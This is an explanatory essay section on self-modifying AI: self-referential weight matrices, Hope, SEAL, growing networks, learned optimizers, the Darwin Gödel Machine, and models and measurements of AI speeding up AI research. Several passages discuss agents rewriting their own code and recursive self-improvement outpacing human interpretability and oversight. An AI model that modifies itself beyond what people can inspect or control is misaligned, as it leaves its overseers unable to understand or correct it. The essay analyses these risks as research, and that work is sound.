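In Titans, fixed weights produce the keys, values and step sizes. A self-referential weight matrix produces them itself, so each update also affects how it will learn from the next input. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made a practical version of an idea from the 1990s. At each step, the matrix W turns the input into an output, a key k, a query q and a step size β, then changes itself by a delta rule:

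W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (W_{t−1}q_t − W_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

This example leaves out the functions that keep the numbers within a suitable range. Suppose the row of W that produces β is (0.2, 0.6). The input (1, 0) gives a step size of 0.2. If an update adds 0.3 to the first entry, the same input gives 0.5, and the matrix learns from it 2.5 times as fast.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that ordinary training sets only the initial matrix, which encodes the first version of the self-modification algorithm. The matrix then changes all its own entries as it runs. This is close to what Cannell meant by learning to learn, except that people chose the formula above and the matrix can't replace it.

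Google's Hope architecture, described in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to language models. Hope has five memories, which store content, produce keys and values, and set the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Each memory also generates its own training targets. The memories are followed by a chain of feedforward blocks that update their weights at different intervals. A block with a 1,000-token interval accumulates corrections over 1,000 tokens, then applies them all at once. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but may overwrite knowledge that the slower blocks preserve.

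At 1.3 billion weights, Hope predicted Wikipedia text better than Titans or a transformer, with a perplexity of 14.39 compared with 15.60 and 17.92. Its average accuracy on eight language tests was also higher, at 58.0% compared with 56.8% and 53.4%. But Hope still had the limits of a compressed memory, even though it rewrites its own learning settings. When models had to retrieve one of several labeled items from a 16,000-token text, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. A variant that kept ordinary attention and adopted only the multi-speed blocks scored 60.8%.

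Behrouz's team also added the multi-speed blocks to already trained Llama 3 models and continued training on 15 billion tokens. In one test, a model had to learn two unfamiliar languages from its input, one after the other. A standard model lost most of what it had gained, while a version with three added levels of memory did nearly as well as when each language was learned separately.

A memory that sets its own step size can become unstable. With a key of length 1, a delta-rule step of size β multiplies the error for that key by 1 − β. A step size of 0.5 halves the error, but one of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so repeated steps make it grow without limit. DeltaNet avoids this by keeping β between 0 and 1. In a self-referential memory, one bad update can also distort the keys and step sizes of later updates. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope to images, reports that instability from unrestricted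 updates was an obstacle, and adds a way to control the step size.

### Models that write their own training data

A model's weights usually stop changing after release. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model direct its own further training. The model reads a passage, writes training examples based on it, and sometimes chooses training settings such as the step size. The system trains the model on these examples, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the kinds of examples that raised its score.

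The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training directly on the passages, and 47.0% after training on SEAL's examples. SEAL's examples also worked better than GPT-4.1's, so the model had learned something about how to write useful training examples for itself.

SEAL changes neither the architecture nor the basic training method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, but that so many possibilities would be hard to construct and test. It therefore keeps SEAL's restriction, so the model specifies only data and settings, and a fixed training procedure applies them.

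### Networks that grow or shrink

Growing a network changes its architecture. Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced in 2015, enlarges a trained network without changing what it computes. To widen a layer, it copies a unit and divides its outgoing weight between the copies. For example, a unit with an output of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, so the total is still 12. To deepen the network, Net2Net inserts a layer that initially passes its input along unchanged.

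Training can then continue from the old network's level of skill. A little random noise helps the copies diverge, since two identical units with identical outgoing weights would receive the same gradients. Pruning does the reverse, removing weights or units that contribute little.

These methods support Cannell's remark that software can expand its layers and add modules more easily than a brain can. But the larger network has to be able to reproduce the smaller one exactly, so each step produces a similar architecture, and a transformer that grows this way remains a transformer. People also normally decide when a network grows and by how much, though a program could decide this instead.

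Chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, which makes irregular changes to a model's structure less useful. For example, setting a random half of the weights to zero saves little time unless the software and hardware can skip the zeros. Changing the size of a layer in a large model can also require engineers to redistribute the work among thousands of chips.

### Learning rules found by training

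A learned optimizer replaces the human-written formula for updating weights with a neural network g:

w_new = w − g(current slope, earlier slopes, progress of training)

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained the best-known example, VeLO, on many small learning tasks. On more than 14% of the test tasks, VeLO was over 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size. It also usually beat a variant of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

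Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 333 years. Its designers described it as having no settings to tune, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users must tell it in advance how many steps training will last. Users can't provide that number for a system that keeps learning indefinitely.

Pope's argument about trainability still applies to VeLO, which uses gradients and so benefits from designs that preserve them. VeLO might even strengthen the preference for known designs, because it was trained on convolutional networks, transformers and other established architectures. A system that used it to test new architectures could therefore underrate unusual ones.

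Reinforcement learning provides the strongest example of an automatically discovered learning rule. Standard methods train an agent to predict quantities that people chose, such as the total reward it can expect. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a program could find alternatives even to such basic concepts. A larger Google DeepMind project followed, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025).

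In DeepMind's system, a separate network receives an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets that the agent adjusts its actions and predictions toward. Many agents learn from these targets, and the system changes the separate network so that the agents earn more reward. Some of the predictions the system discovered were about upcoming large rewards or how varied the agent's future choices would be.

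*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule scored 13.86 on Atari games, on a scale where a human player scores 1, beating earlier human-designed rules. The rule also worked on game collections that weren't used to discover it, and a version discovered with more varied games performed even better.

This result weakens an argument from the LessWrong post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The post argues that automated design suits algorithms that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, rather than learning algorithms, which have simple principles but need a whole training run for each trial. Its author knew of no automatically designed learning algorithm with state-of-the-art results, but DeepMind has since produced one.

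Another part of the argument still holds. In the comments, the author examined an earlier search that had discovered a loss function, the formula that scores an agent's errors. The author estimated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, about as much as 13 characters of plain text, while people wrote the thousands of lines of code around it. DeepMind's rule is a trained network, so it contains far more information, but people still designed the agents, the separate network and how the two interact. The rule can also stay fixed after the search ends, while new agents use it.

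### Agents that edit their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that there was no feasible way to build one until capable language-model agents appeared. Later systems test changes instead of proving that they are beneficial.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

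After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On a second benchmark with several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better editing tools and begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best agent on the software problems had scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed that path. When a fixed agent made all the changes in the same search, scores improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

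A run took about two weeks and produced a new version roughly every four hours. That is fast by human standards, but the changes affected only the program around the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and not the model itself. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the final program, its success rate was 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original program, so the gains didn't depend on one particular model. The team left retraining the model to future work, although the agents' programming language would in principle allow it.

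The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the older picture of an AI that rewrites its source code than to Cannell's forecast of changes inside the network. People can read its edits, and the archive records where each one came from. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex code that people can't interpret.

The system could not change its method for choosing parents or the instructions that led an agent to modify itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in one editable program, so the improvement method can change too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants because a high test score doesn't guarantee that the agent is good at improving itself, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)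 describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

### What has kept self-modification limited

The clearest obstacle to changing all of a model's weights during use is the amount of computation required. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one such update on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The update also makes the stored keys and values obsolete, because the old weights produced them. The paper instead updates only the weights that produce queries, so the stored keys and values can be reused.

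Changing a model's weights separately for each user also takes more memory. A provider can serve many users with one copy of a model if the weights are the same for everyone. At two bytes per weight, a separate copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 5.6 terabytes per user. Storing only a small set of changed weights for each user takes much less memory, which favors fast weights and other limited updates.

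Exact updates also run inefficiently on chips, because each one depends on the result of the one before. Titans therefore splits a text into chunks and calculates all the gradients in a chunk from the memory's state at its start. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that many earlier chunk methods gave up separate step sizes and momentum for each token. Its method keeps both and trains at about the same speed, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A model using this method found a hidden password more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as its training texts. Hardware limits can therefore be overcome, but people had to derive a suitable formula before chips could run this form of self-modification efficiently.

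### Fixed plans with changing contents

Hope partly fits Cannell's forecast because it adjusts how it learns while it runs. But the largest version tested on language had less than 1/2,000 as many weights as Kimi K3. None of the large open models described earlier redesigns its own layers while it runs. In December 2025, Behrouz and colleagues still described language models as largely static after deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have gone further in private.

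Pope's claim about slow architectural change has held up so far in these systems. Fast weights, Hope and SEAL all change within a plan that people fixed in advance, and even networks that grow tend to remain close to their earlier form. But most of these systems can't replace their overall design, so they don't show what a system would do if it could.

Behrouz and colleagues describe both architectures and optimizers as collections of memories that learn at different speeds. On this view, a transformer combines two extremes, since attention adapts to every token while the feedforward layers stop changing after training. This description makes very different architectures look alike, which favors Pope's cluster claim. It also leaves the learning rule and the speed of each memory as the main things to vary. Cannell expected machines to take over the design of learning rules as well.

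A fixed architecture might not keep these systems easy to understand. Some interpretability tools link a fact to particular neurons, but the role of those neurons may change if the feedforward blocks keep learning. Researchers can reproduce the changes by processing the same text again if every conversation starts from the same weights. But if the changes last, copies of one model will drift apart as they learn from different users, and an analysis of one copy may not apply to another. Cannell worried about systems that change separately in many organizations, which could happen even if their architecture stayed the same.

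## Whether recursive self-improvement would break the pattern

Existing self-modifying systems mostly change parts of themselves within an overall design that people fixed, and none of them does all the research behind its own successor. If one did, each improvement could help produce the next, and today's searches might be a poor guide to later designs. Measurements from 2026 show that AI is already speeding up AI research, but the public evidence doesn't show whether architectures are changing more as a result.

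### How feedback changes growth

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with the example of an AI that stores its memories using some algorithm X. If someone asks it for a better storage algorithm, it can treat this as an ordinary programming problem. But X is also part of the AI, so it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach the next problem with a better memory. People can't rewrite their brains this way. Writing and science made them far more productive but didn't change the algorithms that evolution built into the brain.

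Yudkowsky compared the difference to compound interest. An investor who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it also earns interest on the interest. Yudkowsky thought that with several such loops feeding one another, progress should "either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

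A trained neural network has no readable program for memory or reasoning that an AI could rewrite line by line. Cannell's version of the argument avoids this problem by treating the network's circuits as the source code. On this view, a system that trains, enlarges and rewires its own circuits would be rewriting its code even if it couldn't read that code as a programmer would, though it would still need the compute for training.

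A simple model shows what feedback can do. Let A be the level of AI ability, and suppose that

dA/dt = cAʳ

Here c sets the pace and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. The table starts with A = 1 and c = 1.

| r | Level at t = 0.9 | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
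| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Infinite at t = 1 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A real system would reach some physical limit first, and the model would stop applying at that point.

Growth can resemble Yudkowsky's middle case even if r is not exactly 1. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so growth looks almost exponential for a long time. At t = 0.9 the level is 2.6, compared with 2.5 for r = 1, although the first curve becomes infinite at t = 10 and the second never does. It would be hard to tell the two apart from early measurements.

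### Whether software can pay for its own improvement

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable, or let more of them run on the same chips. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work.

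Economists often describe this contest with an equation for the growth rate of a technology A, given research effort E:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that software has improved at a steady rate while people supplied the effort. Then the growth of E^λ must have just offset the growth of A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If AI takes over the research, effort grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

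dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier model with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which would mean that software used to double more often than research effort did. For example, if software doubled every six months and effort every twelve, λ would be twice β.

Forethought collected estimates of how quickly software has reduced the computation needed for a given result. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition systems, every 4 months for Go programs and every 8 months for language models. The cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months and concluded that software probably improves faster than the research workforce grows, which implies acceleration.

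The past rate may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because computing budgets were growing quickly at the time. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the budget. That part of the gain would stop growing if budgets did.

Forethought also defines software broadly, to include training methods, data, prompts and the programs that surround a model, as well as its architecture. By this definition, a software intelligence explosion could happen while every model remained an ordinary transformer.

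### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work speeds up by a factor s,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process runs about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the process would run only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

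A commenter in the 2021 thread argued that this limit could make progress sudden. A self-improving system may achieve little while human-built parts hold it back, then improve very rapidly once those parts are gone. Suppose AI does its share of the work 1,000 times as fast as people. The whole process then runs 9.9 times as fast if that share is 90%, 91 times if it is 99% and 1,000 times if it is 100%. An outside observer who saw tasks being automated steadily might not expect such a jump near the end. Architecture design is one of the human-built parts that Cannell expected to disappear.

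However, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, and people do more of a task when it takes less time. Kwa (2026), of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, studied this effect at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time. If useful work required code and everything else in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold rise rules out such a strict bottleneck.

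Under a common assumption about how the two kinds of work combine, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other plausible assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work hardly change the result. The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote code that was perhaps 1.8 times as long. Adjusting for that reduces the increase to about twofold. Kwa's estimate is around 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

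Computing power is harder to get around, because researchers test most ideas by training models. How much extra labor helps then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that

speed of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, ten times the labor makes research 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times the labor makes it 12.6 times as fast. There is no ceiling. But suppose instead that thinking is a poor substitute for experiments:

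speed of research = 2 / (1/labor + 1/compute)

Now ten times the labor gives a speedup of 1.8, and no amount of labor can raise it to 2. The two formulas give similar speedups for small increases in labor, such as 1.46 and 1.33 for twice the labor. A modest speedup is therefore weak evidence about whether a much larger one is possible.

Forethought responds to this objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. It makes a similar argument about training time. If each new model takes four months to train, a company can train at most three in succession per year, no matter how capable its researchers are. But if each run takes half as long as the one before, any number of runs will take less than eight months in total. However, companies can use efficiency gains to train larger models instead.

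Training time also limits how often an architecture can change. A system that trained each new design from scratch for four months could adopt only three a year, about as often as the GLM family changed in 2026. Converting an existing model would be faster.

In practice, the stock of chips is growing quickly. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times faster each year even without more labor. Better models also bring in revenue that helps pay for more chips. This is also a feedback loop, and it doesn't require new architectures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Such growth may not last. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed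 in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, is an early example of the loop. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to choose which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini models themselves 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. It also sped up a routine for attention by as much as 32.5%.

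Amdahl's law explains why the overall saving was so small. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%. The new routines calculate the same products as the old ones, so Gemini's architecture didn't change.

A much larger measurement followed in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It used an index that combines many tests into one score, and it included unreleased Anthropic models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5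 to 2.8.

The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have been slower. The released models alone could also reflect a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

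METR concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On that estimate, the current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one but would be 1.18 times without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

AI must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models become more capable through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth, and only the improvement in methods sped up. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

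Finding methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labor. Cotra's range at this point is four to nine times as much labor. It rises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are unreliable. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR study in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

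The estimates in circulation measure different things.

| Quantity | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8 | Anthropic's count |
| A researcher's output, from coding help alone | About 2.5 | Kwa's model |
| Labor speedup behind a doubled pace | About 10 | Cotra's model |
| Annual gain in test scores | 1.9 | METR's measurement |
| Current pace compared with the pace without AI | About 1.6 | METR's guess of 80% |

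Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

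Anthropic's own public estimates have been slightly lower or more hesitant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

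Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its sale of shares, stated that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan.

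### How soon the loop might close

The measurements led some forecasters to expect full automation much sooner. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, the AI Futures Project had described AI taking over AI research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that, by METR's estimate, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. The forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

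Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. On 27 November 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The debate came three weeks after METR's report, so the measurements had not settled the question. Forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

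Neither forecast is about architecture. An automated researcher that surpassed every human could still spend its time refining transformers if that were the best use of its computing budget.

Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI systems contributing to AI research could cause a fast takeoff, with progress accelerating sharply around the point where they contribute more than people do. Pope expected this process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave room for experiments along the way, and expected most alignment techniques to keep working. Progress could therefore become twice as fast, or even ten times as fast, without contradicting Pope's view of where designs end up.

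### From faster research to different designs

Measures of AI progress usually don't distinguish between its causes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses "effective compute", defined by how much more computation older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. If a model uses twice the computation and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The figure would be the same whether the better algorithms came from a new architecture or cleaner data. The A in the growth model has the same problem, because it measures a system's capability but not its design.

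Faster research could produce many small edits to a familiar design, better data and training, or a different architecture. Most of the public evidence points to better training. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which requires no new architecture. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3.

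Forethought argues that the largest software advances in the use of language models were new abilities rather than savings in computation. For example, without any change to the network's architecture, training on human feedback turned models that imitated internet text into useful assistants, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning improved the models' answers.

None of this evidence covers the internals of Anthropic's models, whose architecture is not public. Anthropic gave METR separate data on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, so the redacted material may show where the gains arose. Until more of it is public, the acceleration at Anthropic could have involved a new architecture in every model or no change of architecture.

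Many architectural edits may not add up to a large change. If a system makes 100 edits of equal size, the design moves 100 steps when they all push in the same direction, but only about 10 (√100) when their directions are unrelated. With unrelated directions, research that is ten times as fast moves a design only about 3.2 times as far in the same period. Some edits also reverse earlier ones, as when the GLM family dropped the recurrent layers it had adopted.

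Abundant research labor could also make searches more conservative. If a company has ten times as many ideas to test and the same chips, each idea gets a tenth of the compute. In earlier searches, short, small trials tended to favor designs that train quickly and resemble the baseline. The company could instead run the same number of trials and put ten times as much thought into choosing them. That might lead to designs less like the baseline, since a researcher who understands why a design works can change several parts together.

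Pope's 2023 article gives a reason to expect little search of any kind. Pope argued that the best known way to get a capable model from a fixed compute budget was to train a single large one rather than vast numbers of small ones with slightly different architectures. Pope doubted that all the tuning behind GPT-4 had used as much compute as its final training run. This is a good argument against brute-force search, but it is weaker against automated researchers that choose their experiments well, because they would need far fewer experiments. The team of agents behind Context-First DeltaNet found a measurable improvement after training only 63 small designs.

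A faster loop would also bring rare jumps closer together, even if searches behaved as before. Twenty years separated the LSTM from the transformer. If research of the same kind ran ten times as fast, the next change of that size might take two years. Pope's cluster claim could still hold if each new design was one of a small number that work well. The slow-change claim would be harder to defend, because people would have much less time to understand each design. This would be less serious if AI sped up interpretability research by a similar amount.

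### What AlphaGo Zero learned for itself

Cannell's most vivid precedent for machines leaving human designs behind is AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind reported in 2017 that this program, starting from random moves and the rules of Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The program didn't need the strategy humans had developed over centuries, and Cannell expected human research on AI to be equally unnecessary.

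AlphaGo Zero relearned how to play Go, and that knowledge was in its weights. People had designed its architecture, a stack of convolutional layers with batch normalization and skip connections, and the program did not alter it. In a separate comparison, DeepMind found that skip connections improved the program by more than 600 Elo points, a lead that means winning about 97% of games. AlphaGo Zero therefore replaced human knowledge within a fixed human design, which Pope and Cannell both already accepted as the normal course of deep learning.

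Even AlphaGo Zero's strategy overlapped with human play. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer some variations that were new to human players. If a search for architectures went the same way, it would first arrive at known designs and later modify or abandon some of them. That would be consistent with both Pope's clusters and Cannell's departures from them.

Go also offers unusually good conditions for relearning. The rules determine the winner exactly, and AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second. An agent that judges each architecture after ten minutes of training gets 144 results a day from one machine and would need 93 years to collect 4.9 million. A company with 10,000 machines could do it in three and a half days. The larger obstacle is that a ten-minute trial of a small model is an unreliable guide to how the design will perform in a large one,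 whereas the same rules decide a practice game of Go and a match.

Developers can partly get around this by predicting large runs from small ones. Pope quotes OpenAI as reporting that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Such predictions are easiest for a familiar kind of network, because researchers first have to measure how a new kind's performance changes with scale.

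In the comparison of LSTMs with transformers, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new design's advantage grows at the same rate, and at full scale it needs only a tenth of the compute that the old design needs. With a tenth of the full budget, it would be 4.2 times as efficient as the old design, and with a hundredth, 1.7 times. With a thousandth, it would be 0.72 times as efficient, so it would look worse than the old design at that scale.

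A search that relied on the smallest trial would reject this design. Running all three trials would reveal its growing advantage, but they would use about 11% of the compute of a full training run, so the compute for one full run could test only nine candidates this way. Better automated researchers would supply more candidates, but that alone would not reduce the compute these trials need. Testing would take less compute if a system learned to predict from a design alone how well it would train, an ability Cannell listed among software's advantages over brains. But the system would have to learn this from already trained designs, and its predictions might be least reliable for unfamiliar ones.
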